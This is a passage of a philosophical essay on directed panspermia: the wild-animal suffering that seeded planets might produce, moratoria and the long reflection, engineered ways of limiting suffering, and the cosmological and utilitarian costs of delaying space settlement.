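Mautner, who values life of every kind, proposes a simpler plan in *Directed Panspermia. 3. Strategies and Motivation for Seeding Star-Forming Clouds* (1997). He would use solar sails 35 centimetres across to launch swarms of microbe packets, each weighing about a milligram, towards gas clouds where new stars are forming. The packets would travel at 0.0005 times the speed of light, taking 2,000 years to cover each light year. One swarm could seed 10 to 100 young planetary systems. Mautner calculates that the carbon in one solar system, used over five billion years, could seed every new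 planetary system in the galaxy. He also coordinates the Society for Life in Space, which aimed to launch its first missions by 2050, according to *Directed Panspermia* (2010) on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight.

Centauri Dreams reports that Soryl and Sandberg think a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores would be enough. It could open by thermal expansion, without electronics. They also think that genetically modifying the microbes could make evolution on the new planet about a thousand times faster.

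Animals would not be an accidental by-product of these missions. Gros wants another Cambrian explosion, and Mautner also wants higher life to evolve.

### Why the animals would probably suffer

In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, O'Brien (2022) argues that suffering on a seeded planet is predictable because the features of natural selection that make it common on Earth, including scarcity and conflict between organisms, would operate there too.

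Sivula notes in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* that a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. If the number of frogs stays steady, a pair that produces 6,000 eggs in its lifetime leaves, on average, two offspring that survive to breed, and the other 5,998 die before breeding. Many die before they can feel anything, but those that live longer may starve or be eaten. The same arithmetic applies on any planet where organisms can have more young than the planet can support.

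This lets us predict early death, but not how much it hurts. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, the unsigned 2025 manuscript, tries to fill this gap by arguing that natural selection favours pain because an animal that feels it learns to avoid injuries, illness and predators, and so leaves more descendants. The manuscript also cites evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward. Missing a reward can be frustrating, while avoiding a punishment brings little pleasure. So an ecosystem that looked nothing like Earth's would still probably contain suffering.

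Pain's usefulness as a warning is a good reason to expect *some* suffering wherever animals evolve, but a weaker reason to expect more suffering than pleasure. Pain that never stopped would be useless as a warning, so selection should also favour periods without it. But selection does little to make death gentler, because a dying animal will usually have no more offspring. All the evidence for these claims comes from one planet.

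### What creators owe their creatures

O'Brien's second argument draws on the ethics of having children and does not depend on adding up pleasure and suffering. He argues that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that the senders of a panspermia mission cannot fulfil them. One such duty, he suggests, is to give those beings a reasonable chance of flourishing. Animals hardly have that chance when only two of 6,000 eggs survive, and nobody could help the rest from another star.

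People who send microbes to other worlds can't know which animals will evolve from them millions of years later, but they shouldn't be surprised if animals do. Gros chooses his microbes so that this can happen. The objection that the senders create only the microbes would be stronger if they wanted only microbes and had taken serious precautions to keep them from evolving into animals.

The manuscript's argument is meant to persuade even people who are unsure whether pleasure or suffering predominates in nature. One person may think that a turtle's pleasure in eating makes up for the early deaths of most of her siblings, while another thinks that nothing makes up for burning alive in a wildfire. People can also oppose seeding because they want more than a slightly favourable balance before creating anyone, dislike large risks, or doubt that anybody can estimate the balance at all.

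This gives the opposition a much broader base, but it leaves out total utilitarians who are willing to act on expected value. The manuscript also sets aside possible benefits to humans. That omission matters for Mars, where people might live, but much less for Genesis, which Gros says is not for human benefit.

### The logger argument

The manuscript considers the objection that if life in the wild is too terrible to create on other worlds, people should also eliminate it on Earth. It calls this the logger argument, after the idea that destroying animals' habitats would be good for them. It replies that someone can condemn conceiving a child with the intention of abandoning it without wanting to kill orphans. Wild animals that already exist generally try to stay alive, and exterminating them could also damage the values of the people who did it.

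The reply is an argument against killing animals, but some ways of reducing wildlife kill nothing, such as declining to turn a desert into a forest. By the manuscript's own account, its argument also applies to creating new wild ecosystems in deserts, near the poles and in dead zones of the sea, though it leaves open whether restoring lost ecosystems is different. Environmentalists may dislike even that conclusion, but it is far easier to accept than exterminating existing animals.

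### Sivula's two variables

Leaving suffering aside at first, Sivula thinks that the value of directed panspermia depends on what has value and on how common life already is. Anthropocentrists think that only humans matter for their own sake. Weak biocentrists also include some other organisms, such as complex or sentient ones, and strong biocentrists include every living thing. His verdicts come to roughly this:

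| View | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Little value | Little value | Little value |
| Weak biocentrism | High value | High value | Little value, unless life descended from Earth's is special |
| Strong biocentrism | Very high value | Unclear, but higher if diversity matters | Unclear |

Nobody knows which column describes our galaxy. By May 2021, astronomers had confirmed more than 4,700 planets around other stars without finding life on any of them, but they know too little about how life begins to say how rare it is. Sivula argues that even a small chance that life is rare could justify seeding, because seeding might allow life to continue for billions of years.

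Sivula makes a similar argument about uncertainty over values. More life might always be better, might add less value as the total grows, or might make no difference. Seeding is good on the first two views and only wastes resources on the third, so someone unsure which is right has a reason to do it. But this argument works only if seeding can't have terrible results. If the microbes might evolve into animals whose lives are mostly suffering, the possible loss is as vast as the possible gain. Sivula therefore concludes that humanity should abstain for now. He would see a robust case for seeding if people became confident that life was rare, that the mission would not threaten life elsewhere, and that suffering would probably not dominate.

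Gros considers the threat to existing life easier to deal with. He would avoid planets with multicellular life, partly because its immune defences might not recognise microbes from Earth. In the worst case, he thinks, those microbes would wipe out nearly everything larger than a microbe. His *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019) suggests that some planets around small red stars may be habitable but sterile because their early atmospheres contained so much oxygen. These would be ideal targets. Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden have discussed using interstellar comets to spread life, but Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia*, which describes their proposal, stresses that people need to know beforehand whether a target already has life.

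A lifeless planet solves only that problem. The probe's inspection can't show whether animals will suffer there a hundred million years later.

### A pause until when?

Soryl and Sandberg propose a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia because people don't know what would happen or how to value it, they might be unable to undo it, and no global body coordinates the use of space technology. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg warns that small countries or rich individuals could soon afford such a mission. He also says that one of the two leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism. So people with different values can agree to wait, at least when neither side has to give up its aim permanently.

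People who agree to a pause may disagree about when it should end. Soryl and Sandberg want it to last until people can predict the long-term results well enough to make an ethically robust decision. If that means predicting millions of years of evolution on an unfamiliar planet, the pause may never end, and a biocentrist who agreed to it would in effect have agreed to a ban. Sivula's condition, that suffering would *probably* not dominate, is easier to meet, but someone who thinks that no amount of good can justify extreme suffering would reject it.

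Waiting also reduces the number of worlds that life could be spread to. Centauri Dreams reports Soryl and Sandberg's calculation that the expansion of the universe puts three more galaxies, with about a billion potentially habitable planets, out of reach each year. Sandberg says that "we cannot wait too long".

### Insurance

Sivula's main reason for not waiting is that humanity may not survive. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but humans may be the only species from Earth that ever becomes able to send life elsewhere. Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity won't survive the next century at one in six. *A longtermist case for directed panspermia*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls seeding a "biotic hedge", insurance against the loss of all life on Earth.

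Insurance is worth buying only if the payout is good. Suppose that a seeded galaxy would turn out to be worth either +100 or −100, and let *q* be the probability that it is good. Let *p* be the probability that humanity dies out before it gets another chance to launch. Launching now is worth

100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 100(2*q* − 1).

If people wait and survive, suppose that they learn which outcome to expect and launch only if it is good. Waiting is then worth 100*q*(1 − *p*), so launching now is better only if

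*q* > 1/(1 + *p*).

With Ord's figure of one in six, *q* must be above 86%. If the chance of extinction were one in two, 67% would be enough. But if the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −100, someone who accepts Ord's figure would have to be more than 98% sure of a good outcome.

The calculation favours waiting in some ways, since it assumes that the survivors will learn the answer and lose nothing by waiting. It also shows why agreement about the risk of extinction would not settle the dispute. Someone who thinks that any living galaxy is better than a dead one puts *q* close to 1 and wants to launch now, while someone who expects wild lives to be mostly bad puts *q* so low that no risk of extinction would justify launching.

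### Later civilisations and good lives

Seeded life might eventually produce intelligent beings, as Mautner hopes in *Seeding the Universe with Life* (2005). They might learn to help the animals around them.

But Sivula gives good reasons not to count on this. He argues that another species is unlikely to replace humans on Earth, because intelligence like ours needs unusual selection pressures and a lot of resources, and because an intelligent species might never develop interstellar travel. The same reasons apply to seeded planets. On Earth, more than 500 million years passed between the Cambrian explosion and the first humans, and some of Gros's planets would be habitable for only a few hundred million years. A civilisation that shared Mautner's aim of spreading life might also seed many more worlds before it learned how to help the animals on its own planet.

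Defenders can also cite philosophers and biologists who think pleasure may outweigh suffering in nature. Nobody has measured either well enough to settle the question. Centauri Dreams adds that all life involves suffering, yet we choose to live. But the humans who say this have survived long enough to make that choice, while most bullfrogs die young. Still, if most wild animals have lives worth living, a total utilitarian has a strong reason to support seeding.

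### Nobody left to correct it

The safeguards for digital minds, such as tests and caps, all need someone to carry them out, whereas directed panspermia has no one to do this. The two sides can bargain over whether to launch and what to send, but neither can change the terms after the launch.

They can't run a useful trial either. Gros would have his probe send its findings back to "anybody still listening", but the findings would describe a planet that had only just received its first microbes. The first animals would be tens of millions of years away. If a planet would normally need three billion years to produce animals, evolution a thousand times faster would still take three million years. Meanwhile, the biosphere could become very hard to remove, especially if its designers had made it as resilient as possible. According to the manuscript, it could last for trillions of years.

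The lack of supervision matters more than whether the minds are biological or digital. A probe running suffering digital minds around a distant star, beyond anyone's reach, would be just as hard to correct as an unsupervised ecosystem. Settlers on Mars could notice that their animals were starving and intervene, although they might choose not to.

Seeding other planets now matters most if humanity dies out, and in that case nobody from Earth will ever come to help the animals there. If humanity survives, its descendants might reach the seeded planets and help, but they could also have seeded those planets later, when they knew more.

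## Ecosystems without suffering as a compromise

In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula asks for research on whether people could seed planets in a way that minimises suffering. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* objects that nobody has shown that anyone is likely to try this, let alone succeed. A bargain could make an attempt more likely, since suffering reducers could support seeding only on the condition that it is designed to minimise suffering. Whether the attempt would succeed is a technical question that depends on what kind of ecosystem the two sides agree to create.

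### Microbes only

A planet of microbes would give Mautner all the living matter he wants, and nothing there could suffer. A microbial ecosystem would also be the simplest to start. Gros expects a newly seeded planet to go through global ecological disasters, such as runaway blooms of algae, before it settles down after a few thousand years. These disasters would cause mass starvation if animals were present, but would harm no one if there were only microbes.

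Seeding a planet only with microbes might postpone suffering without preventing it, since Earth was once a planet of microbes too. In Gros's chronology, bacteria had most of their present molecular machinery by 2.9 billion years ago. Eukaryotes, the more complex cells that make up all plants and animals, had evolved by about 1.8 billion years ago, and the Cambrian explosion eventually followed.

Some of the steps towards animals seem easy, since multicellular organisms evolved at least 25 separate times. The step from bacteria to eukaryotes may be harder. Gros says nobody understands why it took about a billion years, given that Earth has about 10³⁰ bacteria and they reproduce within hours or days. His own mission would carry eukaryotes to skip this delay, but a mission meant to avoid animals should carry only bacteria.

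### Planets that are habitable only briefly

Another precaution is to choose planets that will become uninhabitable before animals have time to evolve. Suppose that getting from bacteria to animals takes three steps, one after another, and that each takes a billion years on average but could happen at any time. The chance of completing all three within 500 million years is

1 − *e*^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%.

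If the mission carries organisms that have already taken the first two steps, the chance that animals evolve is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or about 39%. Seeding a few hundred solar systems would satisfy Mautner. If people seeded 300 planets, animals would evolve on about four in the first case and about 118 in the second. If engineers made evolution a thousand times faster, which Centauri Dreams reports as a possibility, animals would evolve on nearly all of them.

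These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many difficult steps there are, or whether evolution on Earth was fast or slow. But they suggest that choosing the right organisms and planets could greatly reduce the number of worlds with animals, though not to zero.

Oxygen matters too, because animals developed on Earth only after it had risen to roughly modern levels. Gros thinks that most habitable planets would need a few billion years to build up an oxygen-rich atmosphere, if they ever did, because their rocks would absorb the gas. Where the rocks have already absorbed most of what they can, it might take only 10 to 100 million years. Parties to a deal to prevent suffering would choose the slower planets. The faster ones that Gros is looking for would be riskier, and the sterile, oxygen-rich planets he considers ideal would be among the worst choices. Lack of oxygen would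 not rule out animals entirely, since a few less than a millimetre long are thought to live without it in the deep sea, but they may be too simple to suffer.

It also matters why a planet will stop being habitable. Stars like the Sun slowly brighten, so it is fairly predictable that a planet already almost too hot for life will eventually become too hot. Planets with unstable orbits or fluctuating levels of carbon dioxide are riskier choices because they might stay habitable longer than expected, or become habitable again.

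Ten planets that are each habitable for 500 million years have the same value in Mautner's kilogram-years as one habitable for five billion, if every planet holds the same mass of life. But Sivula wants seeded life to outlast life on Earth, and life on all ten planets would die out first if people seeded them now. The planets would be useful as insurance only if something sterilised Earth in the meantime, which human extinction alone would not do. This precaution therefore sacrifices little of what Mautner values but most of what Sivula hopes to gain.

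### Supplied nutrients and genetic limits

Engineers could make microbes depend on a nutrient that the microbes cannot produce and the planet lacks. A machine would have to supply it, and if the machine stopped, even through neglect, the microbes would die. Most other precautions let life evolve freely if people neglect them.

This also makes the arrangement unattractive to the growth side. The microbes could live only where the machine delivered the nutrient and could not outlast the machine, so they would be no use as insurance. The arrangement could also fail completely if a single microbe evolved a way to make the nutrient or do without it, because its descendants could then spread across the whole planet.

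A genetic limit would instead disable something that the microbes need in order to evolve into animals. The main threat to it is the number of microbes. Suppose that a limit fails once in every 10¹⁰ cell divisions, and that a planet has as many bacteria as Earth, each dividing once a day. That makes about 4 × 10³² divisions and 4 × 10²² failures a year. Engineers could add more limits and hope that they never all fail in the same division. If the failures are independent, three limits would fail together about 400 times a year, four about once in 25 million years, and five less than once in the lifetime of the longest-lived star.

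Unfortunately, the limits can fail one at a time, in different cell divisions. If a microbe with one broken limit does as well as its neighbours, its descendants will survive, and the second limit can break in one of them a million years later. Extra limits give lasting protection only if losing any one of them is fatal or at least a serious handicap. That might be possible for a gene that the cell needs every day, but it is much harder for a limit whose only purpose is to stop cells from joining into larger bodies, because losing that limit doesn't harm the microbe.

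According to Centauri Dreams, McKay, Davies and Worden have proposed a more direct method, a "kill switch" that would destroy the seeded life if the planet turned out to have life of its own. To prevent suffering, someone would have to use the switch before animals evolved, and any microbes in which it had stopped working would survive. Natural disasters can't be relied on to wipe out animals that evolved later. Gros finds it surprisingly hard to think of a single event that would kill all multicellular life on a planet. The worst mass extinction on Earth killed 80 to 96% of marine species, and biodiversity recovered within nine million years.

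### Permanent stewardship

Someone could stay near the planet and destroy any organisms that were becoming too much like animals. If *r* is the chance each year that this stewardship ends for good, the probability that it lasts 500 million years is about *e*^(−500,000,000*r*). For that probability to be 90%, *r* has to be about one in five billion. A steward with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year would last a million years on average, far short of the 500 million needed.

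The steward would probably be a machine, but Tomasik doubts digital agents that learn and change could reliably keep the same goals for billions of years. He suggests that agreements between distant regions might hold better if every region contained members of all the factions, who could keep each other in check. The two sides could likewise each appoint a steward. But if one steward disabled the other, people many light years away might not find out, or might be unable to do anything about it.

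Bacteria can at least be left unmanaged for long periods. If the stewards disappeared and others arrived a million years later, the new stewards would probably still find only bacteria. Animals in a managed park could starve within weeks if their care stopped.

### Plants and fungi

A habitat with forests, meadows and mushrooms but no animals would offer people who value diversity more than bacteria would, and settlers could enjoy it. It would contain no suffering unless, as Owe suspects, plants can feel. Its managers would have to find substitutes for the animals that pollinate flowers and spread seeds, or choose plants that rely on the wind.

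The most likely failure is that animals get in. Mites and worms could arrive in soil, or later settlers who miss birdsong might import birds. Enclosed habitats are safer in one respect, because without maintenance they would probably leak or freeze and everything in them would die. Plants on a terraformed planet could survive after its managers had gone. The planet would already have eukaryotes and oxygen, so animals might evolve there much sooner than on a planet with only bacteria. For the same reason, plant seeds, which Sivula mentions as possible cargo for interstellar missions, would be a worse choice than bacteria.

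### Animals with few, well-kept young

Total utilitarians gain nothing directly from bacteria or mushrooms. If they want wild animals with good lives, engineers may have to redesign the animals.

Johannsen (2020), in *Editing Nature*, argues for research on doing this to animals on Earth. The gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell repairs the cut using an edited gene. Engineers can make the edited gene copy itself. If an animal inherits it from one parent and the ordinary version from the other, the edited gene cuts the ordinary one, and the cell repairs the damage by copying the edited gene. The animal then passes the edit to nearly all its young instead of half. This process, called a gene drive, can spread a trait through a wild population from a few released animals. Researchers have done it with insects in laboratories. On a new world, engineers wouldn't need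 a gene drive because they could edit the first animals they brought.

Some animals have thousands of young and abandon them. Johannsen would like to change these animals so that they have a few young and look after them. He also discusses turning carnivores into herbivores, an idea he credits partly to David Pearce's *Reprogramming Predators* (2015). He admits that either change may be impossible, but he prefers both to letting the species die out. One of his reasons, which the growth side would welcome, is that a world with many flourishing animals contains more welfare and more kinds of animal than a world with few.

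The change could prevent a huge number of early deaths. If a pair of bullfrogs in a stable population had four young instead of 6,000, two would be lost before breeding, rather than 5,998. But those two would still have to die or fail to breed, because if all four bred, the population would double every generation and be about a thousand times larger after ten. Johannsen notes that if carnivores stopped hunting, something else would have to control the numbers of their former prey.

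Natural selection would also work against the new design, because frogs that raised slightly more young than their neighbours would leave more descendants. Once a mutation with an advantage *s* is established in a population of *N* animals, it takes very roughly (2/*s*) × ln *N* generations to spread to all of them. For a 1% advantage and a million frogs, that is about 2,800 generations, or less than 3,000 years if each generation takes a year. The right mutations might take much longer to appear, but animals could probably return to their old habits far sooner than bacteria could evolve into animals.

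### Animals that feel less pain

Johannsen's second choice is to remove some animals' capacity to suffer. An animal that felt no pain would be in constant danger of injury. People born unable to feel pain often burn themselves or walk on broken bones without noticing. Johannsen therefore relies on a distinction between sensing pain and minding it. Animals that sensed pain without minding it would still be warned when something was harming them. In two studies he cites, researchers altered the genes of mice so that the animals still sensed pain but minded it less or not at all.

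Pearce's more ambitious idea is to replace pain with gradients of wellbeing. An injured animal would feel less good than before, but never bad, and the drop would prompt it to stop what it was doing. A total utilitarian would prefer such an animal to one that feels very little. No one has bred one, so it is unclear whether a fall from great to mild happiness would make a deer run from a fire fast enough.

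Johannsen has several doubts about his own proposal. Suffering is more memorable than discomfort, so animals that can't suffer may be worse at learning what to avoid. In a note, he adds that anything we would call pain probably involves at least a little distress. The animals' lives would become less terrible but not necessarily good. They might also enjoy less, since people who take medicine for anxiety often report that it dulls excitement too. Someone focused on reducing suffering can accept duller pleasures, but for a total utilitarian, duller pleasures could remove the reason for creating the animals.

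The doubt about learning also affects how long the change would last. If distress helps animals survive, natural selection will tend to restore it, as *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* would predict. Johannsen suggests a version that might last longer, in which animals cannot suffer during their first few weeks, when most of them die, but the survivors have a normal capacity for pleasure and pain. A hatchling that can do little to escape a predator gains little from distress, so selection to restore it at that age should be weaker.

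Developing any of these animals could cause suffering too. In 1985, US government researchers inserted a human growth hormone gene into pig fetuses. The 19 pigs that reached maturity were all sterile, and some had ulcers, arthritis or deformities. Johannsen thinks such risks can be justified because success might spare trillions of future animals. He would start with insects, which he considers probably not sentient, and later use mice that cannot suffer. His justification is weaker for a lifeless planet, where there would be no future animals to spare unless people created them.

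### Robots and simulations

Tomasik's robot animals and simulations are for people who want the spectacle of wildlife and don't mind whether it is biological. Designers would switch off the robots' conscious suffering at certain moments, such as when another animal eats them. Some suffering would probably remain, because robots need something like pain to get around. But the designers could leave out predators, which would remove both the pain and the fear of being eaten. If the robots also didn't compete for resources, they could manage with simpler minds than the animals they imitate.

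The designers should also make sure that the robots can't build copies of themselves. If they could, and the copies varied, the robots that competed best would multiply, and they might evolve pain and fear just as animals did. Robots built in a factory can't multiply this way, and if the factory closes, they eventually stop working.

In Tomasik's simulations, the program would skip the computations that amount to suffering. This is easiest when the suffering is brief. A program could show a wolf catching a deer and then go straight to the carcass. But a deer with a broken leg may limp, hide and eat badly for weeks because it is in pain. To show those weeks, the program has to compute the deer's reaction to pain or replace it with something else, such as a script based on how injured deer behave. The more of the deer's life the program replaces, the less accurate the simulation may become,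 which would matter more to a biologist than to a tourist.

Software doesn't have to mutate, so this arrangement could last as long as the owners kept to it. They could also end it quickly by restoring the missing computations, and visitors might see no difference.

### Combining the terms

The two sides don't have to choose the same ecosystem for every world. They could put bacteria on distant planets, where nobody will be present, and keep animals in a few parks close to settlers who can feed them and limit their births. The table compares what people with different growth-oriented values would give up under each option, and what would happen over time.

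| Ecosystem | Cost to the growth side | Suffering removed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria on long-lived planets | Low for Mautner, high for people who want animals | All, until animals evolve | Perhaps billions of years, or longer with stewards |
| Bacteria on short-lived planets with little oxygen | Also loses most of the value as insurance | Nearly all | Probably until the planet becomes uninhabitable |
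| Microbes that need a supplied nutrient | High, since they are few and cannot outlast the supply | All | Until the supply stops or the microbes no longer need it |
| Plants and fungi in enclosed habitats | Moderate for people who value diversity, high for total utilitarians | All, unless plants can feel | As long as managers keep animals out |
| Plant-eating animals with few young | Low for total utilitarians, high for Hettinger, who values predation | Predation and most early deaths | Perhaps thousands of years without management |
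| Animals that suffer less | Possibly duller pleasures | Much of the distress | Uncertain, since selection may restore it |
| Robot animals | Low for people who want a spectacle, high for Mautner and Dennett | Most, if the robots feel little | As long as a factory makes them to the agreed design |
| Simulated wildlife | Similar to robots, with some loss of accuracy | Depends on how much the program skips | As long as the owners leave the program alone |

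## What it costs to wait

Research might resolve some of the doubts about redesigned animals, such as whether a deer that never suffers would still run from a fire. Suffering-focused people might therefore ask growth-oriented people to agree that nobody settles other stars until researchers know more. How much growth-oriented people would lose by waiting depends on what they value. Some of them should consider a million-year delay a small loss, while others could lose nearly everything they hope for if they waited a century.

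### Ten trillion lives a second

Stars are already giving off light that a civilisation settled around them could use. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives each second of delay prevents. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, a low figure, and that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay prevents 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion every second.

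The number is far higher if people can be digital. Bostrom cites estimates that a star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ digital people at once, and each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, that each counts in full however many others there are, and that it doesn't matter when they are lived. He calls the first assumption weak, in the sense of undemanding, because a civilisation advanced enough to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. People who give priority to preventing suffering would answer that such a civilisation might not provide those conditions for everyone.

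Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, even though the estimate seems to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody today could delay settlement by more than years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, would lose everything. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of one by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion.

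### Three galaxies a year

Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space is speeding up. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, a signal sent today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

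3 × 1/16,500,000,000,

or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord gives as about one in 5 billion. This comes to three galaxies a year, the same figure as in Soryl and Sandberg's calculation. Slower ships would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that delay costs almost the same proportion at any speed above 2% of the speed of light.

These figures assume the standard model of cosmology. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and it would lose less by waiting. If the expansion accelerated more than the model predicts, it could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, leaving less time for everything. Ord says that current measurements fit the standard model but cannot yet exclude the alternatives.

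The table combines his rate with Bostrom's lower estimate, which covers only the Virgo Supercluster.

| Pause | Galaxies lost | Share of reachable galaxies | Lives lost in the supercluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 300 | 0.000002% | 10²³ |
| 10,000 years | 30,000 | 0.0002% | 10²⁵ |
| 1 million years | 3 million | 0.02% | 10²⁷ |
| 50 million years | 150 million | 1% | 5 × 10²⁸ |

### Why the same pause looks huge and tiny

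A million-year pause would mean 10²⁷ fewer lives in the supercluster, more than a hundred thousand trillion for every person now alive. But that is only 0.1% of the 10³⁰ people who could live there in total if its stars stay usable for a billion years.

For a total utilitarian, 10²⁷ lives are a real loss, even if they are only 0.1% of the total. The percentage is useful because the benefits of waiting also grow with the total. A pause that made all the remaining lives just over 0.1% better would make up for the loss. The number of lives is more useful for comparing the pause with something whose benefits don't grow with the total, such as a donation to a hospital.

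Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also thinks that the relative loss is what matters. If a pause costs a share *d* of the reachable galaxies and makes what people do with the rest better by a proportion *g*, it is worth accepting when

(1 − *d*)(1 + *g*) > 1.

For a million-year pause, *d* is 0.0002, so any improvement above about 0.02% is enough. If settlement would otherwise have an 80% chance of going well, the pause only has to raise that to a little over 80.016%. Faster ships could also make up for the delay. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so a 0.01% increase in speed would be more than enough.

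The threshold is higher if starlight is the main resource, because stars keep burning during the wait. Adding the 0.1% for this loss, which is the kind Bostrom describes, to Ord's 0.02% gives a threshold of about 0.12%. But Ord doubts that the wasted starlight would matter much to an advanced civilisation, because stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%.

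Digital minds could even benefit from a very long wait. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy might allow a trillion times as much computation, although he treats this as an upper bound because the hardware may not work in such cold. So a patient civilisation could have good reason to reach distant galaxies early and create most of its digital minds much later.

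For most growth-oriented people, the risk of extinction during the pause is a bigger concern than the loss of receding galaxies. Suppose that staying on Earth adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, compared with spreading out. A pause of 10,000 years would then reduce the expected future by about 1%, and a pause of a million years would reduce it by 63%. The added risk would have to fall to about one in 5 billion per year to matter as little as the receding galaxies. At anything near today's level of risk, a long pause makes sense only if the pause itself makes humanity safer.

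### Who would find delay expensive

By a total utilitarian's measure, a century's pause loses almost nothing, but people alive now could lose nearly everything they might personally gain from settlement. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares mainly about people who already exist or will exist anyway. Delay would matter much to these people only if some of them could live long enough to use the resources of other stars, which would require breakthroughs such as halting ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of those breakthroughs below about 1%. They could give people billions of years of life, so this utilitarian has to weigh the danger of moving too fast against the danger that people die of old age first.

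People who think that creating happy lives is neutral see no loss in an empty galaxy, yet they may be in more of a hurry than people who want to fill it. A deal could make waiting less harmful to them by pausing settlement but letting medical research continue. If that research succeeded in time, many of them could live through a century-long pause.

Anyone who discounts the future would also lose a lot by waiting. Bostrom says that his conclusion survives *some* discounting, but at 1% a year, a hundred-year pause removes 63% of whatever value settlement had. Each year of waiting loses about 50 million times as much as Ord's rate suggests. But someone with that discount rate has little at stake in the distant future anyway, since reaching half the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light.

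Anyone with rivals can lose a lot by waiting, since a 1% chance of losing the whole future to someone who doesn't wait is as large an expected loss as the galaxies that recede out of reach over 50 million years. But people who think value levels off after the first few million inhabited worlds would see little loss in waiting, as long as humanity survives to settle those worlds.

### What suffering reducers would gain

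If settlement went ahead unchanged after a million-year pause, it would produce almost as much suffering as it would have without the pause. Suppose that 10¹¹ minds would have suffered without the pause. Losing 0.02% of the galaxies would spare about 20 million of them, and the other 99.98% would still suffer.

A pause could even increase suffering. People who favor growth would gladly use the time to build faster ships, and a 1% increase in speed would let them settle about 3% more volume. If the same share of minds suffered there, about 3% more minds would suffer. Reducing extinction risk has a similar effect because it makes settlement more likely. Both sides could, however, want better treatment of the minds that settlers create.

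So suffering reducers gain mainly if the pause changes what happens afterwards. If the pause has a 5% chance of leading to safeguards that halve the suffering, it prevents 2.5% of the suffering on average, 125 times as much as losing the galaxies does. Scientists might learn to recognise suffering in unfamiliar minds, or settlers might change their values.

Keeping the choice open also has option value, but that value is limited. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces Lukas Gloor's argument against the view that humanity should simply survive and leave moral questions to its descendants. He argues that descendants wise enough to change course for moral reasons would probably avoid most bad futures anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people are in control. He still grants that option value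 counts for something, partly because our descendants will know more.

Gloor's argument is about survival, and it applies less to an agreed pause, which could bind careless settlers as well as thoughtful ones. But it means suffering reducers should care who makes the decision at the end, because a thousand years of waiting would help them little if the people in charge by then don't care what was learned.

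A pause is easier to agree on because it gives both sides more time to persuade people, so both can expect to benefit. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning the argument, both may prefer to wait, although they can't both be right. Waiting also has a downside for suffering reducers who hope that settlers will rescue beings elsewhere, because those beings, if they exist, would go longer without help.

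### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for a pause is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill both support. Ord would have humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then reflect on what it wants, and then set out to achieve it. He thinks the reflection should come before bold steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology.

In the interviews that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what has value for 10,000 years. They would have much better technology and knowledge than we do, but would not yet move to the stars. Elsewhere he suggests a million years. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, collects other suggestions, which start at a few centuries. If the world really were safe by then, a total utilitarian would lose little by waiting for any of these periods.

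*For A Deep Reflection* defends the idea by imagining that people had settled space a few hundred years ago, when they might have taken slavery with them. If they settled it today, they might take factory farming. The essay also points out that much can depend on an abstract question, since a vast number of people who are only just happy could be ideal on the total view but terrible if a life has to pass a higher threshold before it adds value.

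*For A Deep Reflection* adds that Ord did not mean his proposal to be exact, and that reflection might not take long. With AI doing much of the thinking, it might make more progress in a few years than people could make in 1,000. This would greatly benefit people alive now, who could survive a wait of a few years. But faster reflection doesn't guarantee agreement, and MacAskill allows that some questions may never have an answer. In that case, he would have part of civilisation pursue art and flourishing and other parts pursue pure bliss. Suffering reducers might consider the two parts equally dangerous.

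### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2021) argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that nobody could stop irreversible change for centuries without something close to a world government. Many small choices, such as where people live and what they buy, add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing them would take much more control than preventing a nuclear war. Ord wants to avoid a single world government and would prefer the minimum of binding international rules, but Hanson thinks this would not be nearly enough.

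Hanson also worries that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. He quotes Stocker, who asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who had managed 10,000 years of shared philosophy would ever want to stop.

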